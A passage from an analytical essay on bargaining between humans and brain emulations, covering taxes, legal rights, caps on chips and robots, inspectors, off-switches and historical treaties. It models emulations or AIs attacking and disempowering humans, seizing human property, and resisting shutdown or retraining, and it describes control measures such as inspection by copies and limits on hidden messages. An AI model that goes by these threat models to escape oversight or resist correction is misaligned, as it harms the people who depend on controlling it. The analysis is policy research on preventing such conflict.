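| Legal rights for emulations | Trade instead of attack | Contracts, property, the right to sue | Courts, and both sides' interest in more trade | Binds while humans have something to sell or lease |
| Caps and inspection | More years of leverage | Permission to run, and limits on their rivals | Chipmakers and inspectors | Weakens unless emulations want the caps too |
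| Choice of the first emulations | Emulations likely to keep promises | More trust from humans | Whoever licenses scans | Needs no enforcement, but competition can dilute it |
| Reserved land and energy | Food, power and somewhere to live | Undisputed use of the rest | Human states | Binds while taking the reserve costs more than it is worth |

### Shares, loans and taxes

Hanson wants humans to own shares in the firms that lend to emulations. He argues that most people would get richer if they spread their wealth evenly across all kinds of assets, including those shares, and if enough of emulations' wages went toward repaying loans. Few people hold such a mix, because their main assets are their future wages and perhaps a house. He suggests letting people trade a fraction of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. He also criticizes tax laws that encourage people to put too much of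 their savings into real estate.

People would have to make that trade early. If a lawyer who earns $100,000 a year sells a fifth of her wages for the next 30 years, the buyer gets an income worth about $307,000 today at 5 percent interest. Once copies have driven lawyers' wages down to $25,000, the same fifth is worth $77,000.

Even if everyone owned an equal share of the chips, the income would not be enough to live on at first. At $2 an hour each, the 40 million chips of late 2026 would bring in $700 billion a year, which is less than $90 for each person alive, before paying for electricity or the chips. The shares would be valuable mainly because of later growth, so anyone who sold them early would lose most of the benefit.

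Shareholders would also need emulations to repay their loans. Hanson proposes that lenders refuse credit to any copy whose relatives have defaulted on purpose, or lend to a whole family of copies jointly. He notes that the law would have to allow this. The threat of losing credit works only while humans control most of it. Self-sufficient emulations could borrow from one another, so a defaulter would suffer only if emulated lenders also refused to lend to it.

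Hanson expects that many people will fail to diversify and then demand that politicians rescue them. If politicians have to do something, he would rather they tax uploads and copies than ban them, and give the revenue to people who would otherwise lose out. Wealth would then grow more slowly than without the tax but faster than without uploads. He admits that the losers are hard to identify and that political systems have often failed to make such deals.

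The copying condition from his lawyer example shows who would pay. With a yearly tax *τ* on each copy, the lawyer agrees to another copy whenever

*w* ≥ *m* + *rK* + *τ*.

In that example, a copy needs $10,000 to live on and $15,000 for its loan, so copying stops when wages fall to $25,000. With a $5,000 tax, it stops at $30,000. Each copy still lives on $10,000, because nobody makes a copy that would have less. Clients bear the tax by paying more for legal work, and fewer copies are made. Human lawyers gain a little because their competitors cost more.

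The same tax would be cruel if it came as a surprise. A copy that had already borrowed and was earning $25,000 would have only $5,000 left after paying its lender and the government. Hanson warns that "especially heavy upload taxes" might be as unwise as treating uploads as property, because they could provoke a revolt. He also concedes in a footnote that, if each copy is counted separately, the tax would take from the poor to pay the relatively rich.

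There is a limit to what the tax could raise in any case. Suppose the number of copies falls by *ε* percent for each 1 percent rise in their wage, and let *c* be what a copy costs without the tax. Revenue is highest when

*τ* = *c*/(*ε* − 1).

With *c* at $25,000 and *ε* at 2, the best tax is $25,000, and it cuts the number of copies to a quarter. A single country could not charge nearly as much, because emulations can leave for another host within days. If *ε* were 11 for that country, the best tax would be $2,500.

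A tax on copies would also require a register of who is an emulation and who is human, and human property is safest under laws that make no such distinction. A tax on land or chip rents would avoid this problem, because whoever owned the land or chips would pay. At first those owners would mostly be human, so the tax would mainly move money from them to other humans.

### Rights in exchange for peace

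Humans could also offer emulations legal rights and hope for peace in return. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue for such an exchange with AI systems that have roughly human abilities but goals that conflict with ours. Emulations would start with a person's goals instead of trained ones. But if the law made them property, their owners, like the owners of AI systems, could shut down or rewrite any that wanted something else, and the police would back the owners.

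Salib and Goldstein first model a world where AIs have no rights. Humans can attack by shutting AIs down, retraining them or controlling them completely, and AIs can attack by permanently disempowering humans. The model's payoff numbers are arbitrary, and only their order matters.

| Without rights | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
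| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither attacked.

Salib and Goldstein consider an AI's right not to be deleted fragile. In their example, humans with an obedient AI workforce they may not delete get 3,500, and the AIs get 1,500. The AIs accept this because they would get only 1,000 by fighting. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could not give the AIs 1,000 and still do better than by leaving them alone. Humans also lose something for as long as they honor the right, so AIs would expect them to stop.

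Salib and Goldstein propose ordinary commerce rather than a peace treaty, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce the treaty. In their example of a single sale without courts, a buyer who takes the goods and keeps the money gains 5, and the seller gets nothing. If both are honest, they gain 3 each, and if both cheat, they get 1 each. When the victim can sue, cheating brings only 2, so both sides deal honestly. They can also keep trading, whereas an attack ends the trade. After 1,667 honest trades, each side has more than the 5,000 it could have seized in a successful attack.

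| With rights | Humans attack | Humans keep trading |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs keep trading | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

AIs would need three rights for this: to make contracts, to own property, and to sue anyone who harms them (a tort claim). To show what happens when property is insecure, Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the wealth of the merchants it arrested. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones because they could not collect debts from anyone the Inquisition had imprisoned. Emulations whose owners could seize their earnings would have the same trouble borrowing, and human lenders would lose them as customers.

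Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade encourages peace. Salib and Goldstein cite Indian cities with a long history of commerce between Hindus and Muslims, which have less religious violence today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. That experiment suggests that owning shares in emulation firms might make humans less willing to attack emulations, as well as richer.

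The new table still has two stable outcomes, because a side that expects an attack does best to attack as well. Let *V* be what each side gets from lasting trade. Trading is the better choice only if the chance that the other side will also trade is above

1,000/(*V* − 4,000).

A 10 percent chance is enough if *V* is 14,000, but the chance has to be over 90 percent if *V* is 5,100. So frightened parties will risk trade only if it is worth much more than an attack.

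Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more trades are needed. But with discounting, even endless trade may be worth less than an attack. If both sides trade once a day and a mind discounts the future by 5 percent a year, endless trade is worth about 22,000 to it. If the mind runs at five times human speed and discounts by 5 percent per subjective year, trade is worth about 4,400, which is less than an attack. At a thousand times human speed, trade is worth 23. Peace in this model therefore depends on the emulations' patience, which would be greater if they slowed down or if their plans followed market interest rates.

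The rights would also have to be hard to withdraw. Salib and Goldstein take them from corporate law, but a state can dissolve a corporation, as Alexander and Simon point out in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026). It has no such power over a natural person, the legal term for someone whose rights the state recognizes but did not create. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AIs should own their weights (the numbers that store what they have learned) and the computers they need, as inalienably as humans own their bodies.

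If emulations owned computers that could never be taken from them, they could not get the loans Hanson describes, because a lender who could never repossess the hardware would not pay for it. The copy that the hardware was meant to run would then not exist. Emulations could instead own their archives outright and rent or mortgage their processors. Archives are cheap to store, so emulations could afford this protection against being erased.

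### Will humans have anything left to sell?

Trade keeps the peace only while each side has something the other wants. Salib and Goldstein answer the worry that humans will become obsolete with comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by hiring someone worse than you at a job if your own time is worth more elsewhere. Suppose Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour, could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice should hire Betty, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees.

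If Alice is an emulation, she can make a copy to do her taxes instead of hiring Betty. If the copy needs 100 chips at $2 an hour each and takes half an hour, the work costs $100, and Betty can charge no more than that. Once a copy can run on ten chips, Betty's limit falls to $10. One commenter on *AI alignment through comparative advantage*, a LessWrong post, similarly objects that an AI is not a fixed size, so it can do more work by adding hardware. A reader of *AI rights for human safety*, the forum thread announcing the article, predicts that new machines will eventually do every task for less than a human can charge and survive.

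Betty's job therefore depends on the price of chips. If chips were so scarce that each rented for $10 an hour, Alice's copy would cost $500 for the half hour and Betty would keep the job. A limit on chip production would protect human wages, slow the growth of emulations' power, and make the owners of existing chips very rich.

In episode 44 of the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan argued to the law professor Peter Salib that wages might fall below what humans need to live, and that explaining a job to a much slower mind might take more effort than the job was worth (Filan, 2025). Salib agreed that both could happen. An emulation running at human speed would have little trouble giving instructions, but for one running a thousand times faster, a five-minute conversation would feel like three and a half days.

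Filan also asked what happens if both sides can foresee the end of useful trade, since expecting a fight then would give them reason to fight now. Salib told Filan he should be "medium worried", and suggested making AIs' rights conditional on rules that slow AI progress without stopping it. For emulations, that would mean tying rights to limits on copying and on robots.

The theory of comparative advantage also leaves out theft. According to a comment on another LessWrong post, *Comparative advantage and AI*, the theorem shows that both sides do at least as well by trading as by leaving each other alone, but it doesn't rule out the stronger side doing even better by killing the weaker one and taking its property.

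Humans could still lease out things they own, such as land or power stations. Salib and Goldstein note that trade in resources lasts only until the resources have moved to whoever values them most. Leasing doesn't have this limit, because the human owner keeps the property and can lease it again when the term ends. But emulations would keep paying rent only if they respected the owner's title, whether or not they still needed human work.

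### Caps, chip factories and inspectors

Salib and Goldstein would grant AIs no right to reproduce, improve themselves or keep their computing private. They suggest making AIs log what they use their computers for, and forbidding them to invest in weapons or political influence. Penalties would depend on how far a violation moved an AI toward ungovernable power, even if it had not yet harmed anyone.

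Emulations would find several of these rules harder to accept than AIs might. The US Supreme Court has called having children "one of the basic civil rights of man", and emulations would remember having that right. Another proposed rule would give regulators a copy of an AI's working weights. For an emulation, that would be a copy of its mind, which regulators could question without the original knowing.

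Limiting the growth in robot numbers could prolong the emulations' dependence on humans by decades. In the earlier example, 100,000 capable robots doubling every year become 100 million, enough to replace human workers, in ten years. If a treaty limited growth to 20 percent a year, this would take 38 years. Small-scale cheating would not quickly defeat the limit. A hidden factory that started with 1,000 robots and doubled them every year would need almost 17 years to reach 100 million, though far less if the doubling time shrank as production grew.

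Chip factories would be easier to watch than robots, since there are few of them and they depend on even fewer suppliers. Humans could keep ownership of the factories and guarantee emulations a steady supply of chips if the emulations promised not to build their own factories. Humans would hold something of lasting value, and emulations would no longer have to fear a sudden cutoff. The arrangement resembles Chadefaux's bargains over power, because it leaves the weakening side able to punish a breach.

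Salib and Goldstein suggest building a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. They think this would harm AIs greatly and humans only a little. In a world with emulations, humans might lose far more, because by then they could be living on rent from those chips. The system would do little to emulations already running, so it would deter a slow grab for power better than a quick one. It would also be an obvious target for a first strike.

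Someone would have to check that both sides kept the agreement, and Shulman describes how copies could do it. His example is two states that distrust each other, each run by copies from a different family. Every inspection team would include copies from both families, running inside an open-source program that prevented tampering. The members would watch the same sensor feeds, and each could raise the alarm independently. They would send only short, public messages, to make hidden codes difficult, and operators would regularly reset them to saved states so that they could not bring a host's secrets home.

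To check that emulations were keeping a treaty with humans, a human government could send copies of an emulated inspector it trusted. If each emulation needed 20,000 chips, one such inspector would cost $350 million a year, so the earliest inspectors would have to be human. If each needed 100 chips, one inspector for every hundred emulations would add about 1 percent to the total cost of running them. Governments would need to trust whoever controlled the inspectors' hardware. They should also be wary of succeeding, because Shulman warns that the same methods could enforce a liberal constitution or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

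Humans also need a way to punish the violations that inspectors find. Hanson mentions holding every copy in a family responsible for what any one of them does, with fines where possible, so that families could insure themselves. But self-sufficient emulations could refuse to pay humans. They might still want caps and inspectors to protect them from each other, and Shulman thought emulations would have good reason to stop ruinous competition among themselves. Humans would then benefit from a treaty they could no longer enforce, but they would have little say over its terms.

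### Choosing the first emulations

Humans have more control over who is emulated first than over anything emulations do later. Shulman recommends "careful selection, testing, and cultivation" of early emulations before competition shapes their values. If copies of a few dozen people fill most jobs, as Hanson thought they might, billions of emulations would share those few people's attitudes toward promises and weaker groups.

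Governments could control who is scanned by licensing scans, because the thousands of microscopes a scan needs would be hard to assemble in secret. Without a policy, people might be chosen for convenience, even if nobody could interview them beforehand. Hanson thought that many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients, people preserved after death in the hope of revival, if the law made it easier to dissect and experiment on their brains.

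Testing also raises moral problems. To find out whether an emulation would betray humans for money, a laboratory might have to put copies into staged situations they believed were real. Shulman also describes improving emulations by trying different training or altered brain software on many copies and keeping the best. He says most software changes would probably leave the copies impaired or mentally ill. An emulation that learned how humans had selected it might trust them less.

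Choosing kind people to emulate could outlast every other form of human leverage, because kind people don't need to be forced to stay kind. But competition could undo the effect of this selection. Suppose 99 percent of emulations come from trusted families, and the rest come from a family that works for less and grows 10 percent faster each month. That family would make up half the population after four years. So humans would also have to limit copying.

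Humans might also disagree about whom to scan. An employer would want someone who works hard for little pay, and an army would want someone who obeys orders. A loyal soldier might be a danger to humans in other countries. Scanning many people from different countries and professions might be safer, and would also prevent one family from speaking for all emulations.

### Land, energy and a place to live

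Wages and dividends are useful to humans only if they can cover food and energy, and an economy that doubled every month could drive up the price of both. Humans could therefore ask for land and energy, in territory under human law, that emulations are not allowed to buy.

Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI short of chips would benefit from hiring humans, who need no chips to live, but an AI short of energy and more efficient than humans would do better to seize the world's power supply and let them starve. Early emulations would not be that efficient. Counting all fuels, an average American uses about nine kilowatts around the clock, or 38 kilowatt-hours for each hour of a 40-hour working week. An emulation on 100 chips uses 150 kilowatt-hours for each hour it works. To use less energy than an American, it would have to run on about 25 chips or fewer.

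After that, reserving energy for humans would take very little from the emulations. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs around 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Reserving land would be a greater sacrifice, because farms and pastures cover over a third of the world's land and emulations would want it for solar panels. They might offer to feed humans from greenhouses in exchange, but humans who accepted would give up land they controlled and get only a promise of food in return.

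Humans who owned land would still be exposed to the heat emulations produced elsewhere. If emulations used 60 times as much energy as humanity does today, which is only about six doublings, and got it from nuclear power or fuel, the waste heat would warm the planet about as strongly as the carbon dioxide humans have added so far. A treaty that reserved land for humans would therefore also have to limit what emulations did outside it.

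A separate human territory would also carry a political risk. Hanson warned against banishing uploads, and humans on a reservation would be just as isolated. They might be safer holding scattered plots under laws that also protected emulations' property, even though an army could defend a single territory more easily. In either case, a modest claim would be safer than a large one, because emulations would have less to gain by taking the land.

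### When to agree on terms

Until the first emulation exists, humans can write laws without any emulation objecting. Once emulations can manage without humans, they can object to any of those laws. Several of the terms also have their own deadlines. Humans have to choose the first emulations before the first scan, sell shares in their wages before wages fall, and announce taxes before copies take out loans.

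Salib and Goldstein would rather grant AIs rights too early than too late. If humans grant rights while they could still exploit AIs, AIs can see that humans are willing to give something up for cooperation. Both sides would then naturally expect peace before either could do the other much harm. Salib and Goldstein also argue that humans could still act against dangerous AIs after an early grant. If AIs did something frightening, humans would unite against them, and "AI rights would not likely stand in the way". But if humans can cancel the rights whenever they are frightened, the rights are a weak promise. Emulations' human relatives might make their rights harder to cancel.

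Delaying emulation has drawbacks even for humans who want more time to prepare. Hanson argues that a delayed transition might be more sudden, because the supporting technology would be more advanced, and that sudden change raises the risk of military conflict. This argument applies only to delaying emulation itself, and humans could still settle the terms while emulation remains decades away.

Unlike AI, emulations also let humans negotiate early, with the people who volunteer for scanning. A volunteer has full legal rights and can hire a lawyer, demand changes or walk away. If the volunteer accepts a tax or a limit on copying, every copy will remember having agreed. Courts may decide that nobody can sign away the rights of a copy who does not yet exist, and the agreement would not bind people scanned in another country under other terms. But emulations would be more likely to consider it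 fair than a law they had no say in.

The best time for humans to seek terms that need emulations' continuing cooperation, such as inspection, may be just after emulations become worth hiring. Emulations could then speak for themselves, and they would badly need chips that only humans could make.

### The ethics of threatening to switch people off

If emulations are people, bargaining with them by threatening to switch them off looks like coercion. We would not let a hospital renegotiate a patient's bill by threatening to turn off the ventilator. The humans making the threat would also have built the off switch and started the emulations on machines they controlled.

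An off-switch could pause a mind without killing it. Alexander and Simon argue that, even if some future AIs had a fundamental right to go on existing, American law would allow a mandatory off-switch that saved their state and let them resume later. They compare it to quarantine and pre-trial detention, which restrict people's liberty to protect others, and they want regular reviews. They think a switch that permanently deleted an AI would be much harder to justify. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that taking an AI offline for a while may not harm it.

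An emulation could lose more than that, since it might wake to find that its child had grown up or its husband had died. The comparison with quarantine also gives little support for using suspension as a bargaining tool. A doctor may isolate a patient who might infect others, but not to get a higher fee. By the same reasoning, humans could suspend emulations that were preparing an attack, but not emulations that refused to pay more tax.

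Another answer is that people often pressure each other without doing wrong. Workers strike, and countries impose sanctions that hurt people who had no part in the dispute. It seems to matter whether the other side is merely denied a benefit or loses something it already has a right to. A chipmaker that refuses to sell new chips stops emulations from multiplying, but doesn't affect those already running. A technician who resigns with a month's notice gives them time to find a replacement or save themselves. Cutting the power to a running emulation without warning is much closer to the hospital's threat.

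A third reply appeals to self-defense. Humans might lose their livelihoods, and possibly their lives, if they gave up all their leverage and emulations turned on them. This could justify keeping a switch, and perhaps using it against a real attack, but not pausing millions of innocent emulations because a few of their relatives had broken an agreement.

Salib and Goldstein try to avoid the moral question by basing rights on how AIs behave, since nobody knows whether AIs can suffer. They say that denying AIs some human rights might not be wrong, though denying them to humans obviously would be. An emulation will remember a human life and protest as its original would have, even if some people doubt that it feels anything. Deciding that it has no moral claims would be much riskier than deciding the same about today's AI.

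Humans might gain less from coercion than from granting rights. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a companion post by Salib and Goldstein, cites a study finding that Russia's industrial output rose by at least 39 percent after it abolished serfdom. They argue that AIs with rights would also work harder and invent more. They suggest that AI companies could take a share of the AIs' earnings and that governments could tax large fortunes. Even if AIs consumed half of everything, humans would be better off once faster growth had made total output twice what it would be with unfree AIs. That would take about 70 years if rights added one percentage point to growth and seven years if they added ten, so humans might lose their leverage before they saw the benefit.

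Threats also weaken the agreements they produce. In most legal systems, someone who signs a contract under duress can later have a court set it aside. Emulations who had accepted human terms to keep their electricity on could cite that rule once they no longer depended on humans for it.

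## Have agreements made from declining power held?

Native American nations, retiring dictators, South Africa's last white government and Britain in Hong Kong all negotiated when they knew, or could have known, that their power was falling. They all faced the commitment problem, since the other side would later be strong enough to break the deal, but some of their terms lasted.

### Treaties with Native American nations

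For nearly a century after independence, the United States made treaties with Native American nations much as it did with foreign powers. *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (Spirling 2014) summarizes a study of around 600 agreements from 1784 to 1911. Spirling wanted to know whether their terms changed in 1871, when Congress took away the president's power to negotiate treaties with tribes, or followed the balance of power. He used software to measure how similar the agreements' wording was. He then placed each agreement on a scale from mild to harsh, according to what it demanded of the tribe, with the help of texts already known to be typical.

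The change in 1871 made little difference to the terms, which had already become harsher in the 1820s as the United States grew stronger and the tribes weaker. The timing fits the account in Plains Humanities, which describes early treaties as a practical alternative to wars that the colonizing powers could not win. After 1812 the balance of population shifted toward the settlers, and treaties became a way to acquire land, often by fraud or duress. Spirling concludes that institutions make little difference to what the weaker side gets when the other side is overwhelmingly powerful.

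His scale measures the terms of each new treaty, not whether earlier treaties were kept. Those were often broken, even when the federal government wanted to keep them. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* describes how George Washington, who feared a war, had the army evict Americans from land that treaties guaranteed to tribes, but more settlers came. In 1861 the Arapaho and Cheyenne signed a treaty that let the president change their earlier treaties with only the consent of Congress.

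Yet the old treaties kept some legal force. According to American Indian magazine's *1871*, Congress agreed to honor about 368 ratified treaties when it stopped making new ones. Judges resolve doubtful wording in the treaties in the tribes' favor, a rule that *Indian Canon Originalism* traces to 1832. The Supreme Court ruled that year that Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land, but the army drove the Cherokee out six years later.

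Courts revived some treaty rights much later. In 1974 a federal judge held that treaties from the 1850s entitled tribes in Washington State to half the fish that could safely be caught in their traditional waters. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that a large part of eastern Oklahoma was still a Creek reservation for the purposes of criminal law. By then, enforcing the treaties no longer threatened the majority's hold on the continent. Humans might also benefit from getting their terms in writing, but a right that goes unenforced for a century is little help to the people who depend on it during that time.

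### Constitutions that outgoing rulers wrote

Dictators and their allies have often done better. *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (Albertus and Menaldo, 2018) examines 122 transitions to democracy between 1800 and 2006. In 80 of them, the new democracy inherited a constitution from the old regime. Such constitutions protect the old elite, for example by overrepresenting friendly parties, giving the army a veto or requiring large majorities for any amendment.

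New democracies later replaced 26 of the 80 constitutions and made major changes in ordinary voters' favor to 12. At least 42 were therefore neither replaced nor changed in this way, although coups ended some of these democracies early and others were only a few years old when the data ended. Some of the replacements strengthened the old elite.

The constitutions also seem to have protected the rulers personally. A dictator whose constitution survived the transition was 25 percent less likely to suffer exile, prison or death, after controlling for factors such as the country's income and how he came to power. But a ruler strong enough to impose a constitution might have been safe without one. Albertus and Menaldo (2013) had earlier found that democracy was associated with more redistribution only where elites were weak during the transition. Statistical controls can only partly separate the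 effect of a constitution from the effect of the ruler's strength.

The protections tended to weaken once the people they were written for were gone. After a former dictator died, the estimated rate of constitutional change was 156 percent higher. Economic slumps made change more likely after his death but had no detectable effect while he was alive. Albertus and Menaldo argue that his death makes it harder for his allies to coordinate, and that younger politicians need less protection because nobody can punish them for the old regime's crimes.

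Chile only partly fits this pattern. General Augusto Pinochet gave up power in 1990 under his own constitution, which provided for appointed senators. In 2005, while Pinochet was alive but in disgrace, Chile abolished those seats and reduced the military's role in politics. Voters rejected proposed replacement constitutions in 2022 and 2023, so a heavily amended version of his remains in force.

If the emulation economy grew quickly, most humans who signed an agreement would still be alive to defend it after humans had lost their power. The emulations who signed might not stay in charge for long, because a 25-year career takes five calendar years at five times human speed and nine days at a thousand times. Their successors could be less committed to the agreement, unless the emulations regularly restored the original signers from archives.

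### South Africa, 1990 to 1996

By 1990 South Africa's white government faced sanctions, unrest and a black majority it could not exclude forever. It negotiated an interim constitution with the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, before the first election open to all races in 1994. An elected assembly then wrote the final constitution, which had to satisfy 34 principles the parties had already agreed. The new Constitutional Court rejected the first draft in 1996 because it did not satisfy all of them.

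The best-known concession came from the rising side. In 1992 Joe Slovo, a former leader of the South African Communist Party, which was allied with the ANC, proposed "sunset clauses" that would share power for a limited time. The Independent reported that he had three to five years in mind. He would accept a compromise if it did not permanently block non-racial democracy. According to We the People SA's *The story of the Sunset Clause*, he also recognized that the ANC had no civil service of its own, and thought a new government would do better to work with the old white officials than to have them sabotage it.

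The ANC's Pallo Jordan objected that the movement would be "building its own funeral pyre" by keeping the old police, army and officials in place, as Green Left's *Winning democracy in South Africa* reports. Slovo turned out to be mostly right. The officials did not bring down the new government, and their protection ended after five years, as planned.

The National Party, which had governed under apartheid, was also entitled to cabinet seats for five years. Albertus and Menaldo write that the party basically had a veto over the country's institutional design. That may be true of the negotiations, but the seats gave the party much less power after the election. It left the cabinet in 1996, complaining that it had too little influence.

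White property has been much more secure. Section 25 of the final constitution lets the state take property in the public interest, but requires "just and equitable" compensation. Amending it takes a two-thirds majority in the National Assembly. In December 2021 the ANC tried to allow expropriation without compensation, but won only 204 of the 267 votes it needed. Daily Maverick notes that white owners still hold most arable land, and attributes this partly to the constitution.

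The government then tried an ordinary law, the Expropriation Act, which President Cyril Ramaphosa signed in January 2025 (Patel 2026, *High Court showdown*). It allows the state to take land without paying in some circumstances, such as when the owner leaves it unused while waiting for its price to rise. The lobby group AfriForum argued in court in August 2026 that section 25 has no category of expropriation without compensation (Nemakonde 2026, *Expropriation Act case*). The Democratic Alliance, a member of Ramaphosa's coalition, has joined the challenge (Hawker 2026, *Unpacked*).

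The clause has survived partly because many black South Africans now rely on it too. Some own homes and businesses, and the pension fund for government employees is one of the largest investors on the Johannesburg stock exchange. Weakening property rights in general would hurt the ANC's own voters. But the new law could worry humans in an emulation economy. Emulations that can put up a building in weeks may think that a human landowner who takes ten years to decide what to do with a field has abandoned it.

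### Hong Kong

Britain knew when its power in Hong Kong would end. It held about nine-tenths of the colony's land on a 99-year lease that ran out in 1997, and the rest could hardly function alone. In the Sino-British Joint Declaration of 1984, it agreed to return the whole territory. China promised that Hong Kong would keep its capitalist system, its own courts and its freedoms of speech and assembly for 50 years. The two governments registered the treaty with the United Nations, but they did not set up a court to hear disputes or agree on a penalty for breaking it.

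China mostly kept the bargain at first. In 2003 around half a million people marched against a security bill, and the Hong Kong government withdrew it. In 2017 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the Joint Declaration was a historical document without practical significance. After huge protests in 2019, Beijing imposed its own security law in June 2020, bypassing Hong Kong's legislature. The next year it cut the legislature's directly elected seats from 35 out of 70 to 20 out of 90. So the political freedoms lasted 23 of the promised 50 years.

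Britain protested that China had breached the agreement, and offered millions of Hong Kong residents a route to British citizenship. It could do little more. Britain's economy had been larger than China's in 1984, but by 2020 China's was more than five times the size of Britain's.

The economic terms have lasted better. Hong Kong still has its own currency, customs rules and low taxes, and money moves freely in and out. Under a law its legislature passed in 2024, most expiring land leases will renew for 50 years, well past 2047. Mainland companies make up most of the value of its stock market, so China would hurt its own firms if it abolished the rules that investors trust.

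### What kept the terms in force

| What upheld the terms | Where it worked | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| A veto or seat in government | Chile's appointed senators lasted 15 years, and South Africa's two-thirds rule blocked an amendment in 2021 | The National Party left the cabinet after two years |
| An outside guarantor | No clear success in these cases | Britain failed to protect tribes after 1814 or Hong Kong's freedoms in 2020 |
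| The weaker side's usefulness | White officials in South Africa kept their jobs for five years | Tribes lost value to the United States as military allies |
| The stronger side's reliance on the same rules | Property in South Africa and Hong Kong, and treaty cases since the 1970s | The army removed the Cherokee despite a court ruling |

A seat in government gave less protection than a high threshold for changing the rules. The majority could outvote the National Party's ministers, but the two-thirds rule let a minority block an amendment without holding any office. Neither would help humans much if every copy had a vote, because emulations could make enough copies to reach two-thirds. Humans would need a separate chamber whose consent was required, and emulations would have to keep respecting its veto even after they came to resent it.

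Outside guarantors have the worst record. In the treaty that ended the War of 1812, the United States promised Britain that it would restore Native American tribes' pre-war lands. It did not, and Britain did not fight another war over them. A guarantor must stay strong enough to punish a breach and care enough to do it. In an emulation economy, perhaps only other emulations could stay that strong. A family of copies that did business with humans could be the guarantor, though it might prefer a share of what other emulations seized.

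Being useful to those in power protects people for as long as they remain useful. The ANC protected the old civil servants for the few years it needed their work. Hong Kong has become a smaller part of China's economy, but China has not found a good substitute for a financial center with its own currency and trusted commercial courts. If humans were useful to emulations only as workers, the terms they negotiated would probably last no longer than their jobs. They would do better to provide something emulations found hard to copy, such as an old and trusted legal system.

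The terms that lasted longest were mostly those the stronger side also relied on. South African and Chinese investors depend on property rules that also protect people with much less power. Hanson bases his case for peace between humans and emulations on much the same mechanism.

### Why short people do not kill tall people

Hanson compares uploads with short people and gives two reasons why short people do not kill tall people. First, they cannot know where the killing would stop. If height becomes an acceptable reason to kill people, hair color may be next, and short people who are blond could then be killed too. Second, short people have tall friends, and live and work among tall people.

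He contrasts this with groups that do fight. Neighboring nations go to war, ethnic minorities rebel against governments run by other groups, and slaves rise against their owners. In each case, geography, culture or law keeps the two sides apart. His advice to integrate uploads therefore covers finance as well as daily life. If humans and uploads lent and sold to each other through the same institutions, anyone who wanted to cancel debts to humans would have to attack the banks and courts that uploads used among themselves.

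This explains some of what happened in South Africa and Hong Kong. It also explains why a tax on human wealth might be more dangerous than a revolt, because a tax can work through the shared institutions instead of destroying them.

### Rules that leave one class out

A society can have secure property rights for everyone except one group, as South Africa did for most of the twentieth century. The Natives Land Act of 1913 reserved about 7 percent of the land for the black majority, a share later raised to 13 percent, while white farmers could mortgage their land and sue over broken contracts. American settlers had secure title to land whose previous owners the army had removed. In both countries the excluded group was easy to identify, so people in the protected group had little reason to fear losing their own rights.

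People vary continuously in height, so any cut-off would be arbitrary, whereas biological humans and software are very clearly distinct. Emulations could agree to cancel only the property rights of minds that run on neurons, and an emulated banker would know that she was not one of them.

Sharing institutions does not prevent a government from freezing an owner's assets either. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, and Western banks and markets kept working for nearly everyone else. Hong Kong's authorities froze the assets of the newspaper *Apple Daily* in 2021, forcing it to close, while the city's stock exchange stayed open. Other owners may have taken these freezes as a warning, and some central banks bought more gold after 2022. But the governments evidently thought the freezes were worth that risk.

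A simple calculation shows how the two arguments fit together. Let *h* be the share of all wealth that humans own. Let *q* be the chance that seizing it would make emulations' own property insecure, and *L* the share of all wealth that emulations would lose if that happened. Leaving out the cost of any fight, a seizure benefits emulations as a group when

*h* > *qL*.

Suppose humans own 2 percent of everything and a general loss of confidence would destroy half of everything. Emulations then gain on average from seizing the human share if the chance of setting off that collapse is below 4 percent. Hanson's argument works if the chance is 10 percent. If emulations are confident that they can exclude humans cleanly, the chance might be 1 percent, and humans would need some other protection.

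Humans could try to raise *q* by making their property hard to separate from everyone else's. If human and emulated investors held shares in the same funds, and emulated banks had lent against those shares, seizing the humans' shares would cause losses at the banks. A public register of which assets belonged to humans would lower *q*. Under the formula, a smaller human share also appears safer because there is less to take, although a very small share might be easier to cancel without disrupting anyone else.

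Hanson's other reason is friendship, which does not depend on where the legal line falls. Emulations would remember being human, and early ones would have human families. But personal and cultural closeness did not protect the Cherokee. By the 1820s they had a written constitution and a newspaper, and many ran farms like those of their white neighbors. Georgia barred them from testifying in court against white people. Integration protects a group better when it includes equal rights to sue, vote and give evidence.

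Even equal property law can be dangerous for a group that is less familiar with it or short of money. From 1887 the American government divided much of the tribes' common land into private plots, partly in the name of integration, and opened the rest to settlers. Many of the new owners sold their plots or lost them over unpaid taxes. Native Americans' land fell from 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934. Humans who owned land under ordinary title could lose it in the same way, without any emulation breaking the law. They might want to put some of it in trusts that nobody could sell or tax, even though such trusts would make humans' property easier to tell apart from emulations' property.

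### Missing cases, and a much faster shift

All four cases involve sides that reached an agreement, so they are an uncertain guide to how declining groups fare in general. Groups that the stronger side destroyed without negotiating left no terms to study. The groups that got the best deals may have done so because they were still fairly strong, and people tend to write more about famous successes and betrayals than about dull agreements that both sides kept. Four cases are also too few to separate the effects of the mechanisms, since South Africa's property clause has benefited from at least three mechanisms at once.

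The stronger side was also always human, so the weaker side's land and labor stayed useful to it for longer. But every early emulation will remember having been human, whereas the Americans who drove out the Cherokee had never been Cherokee.

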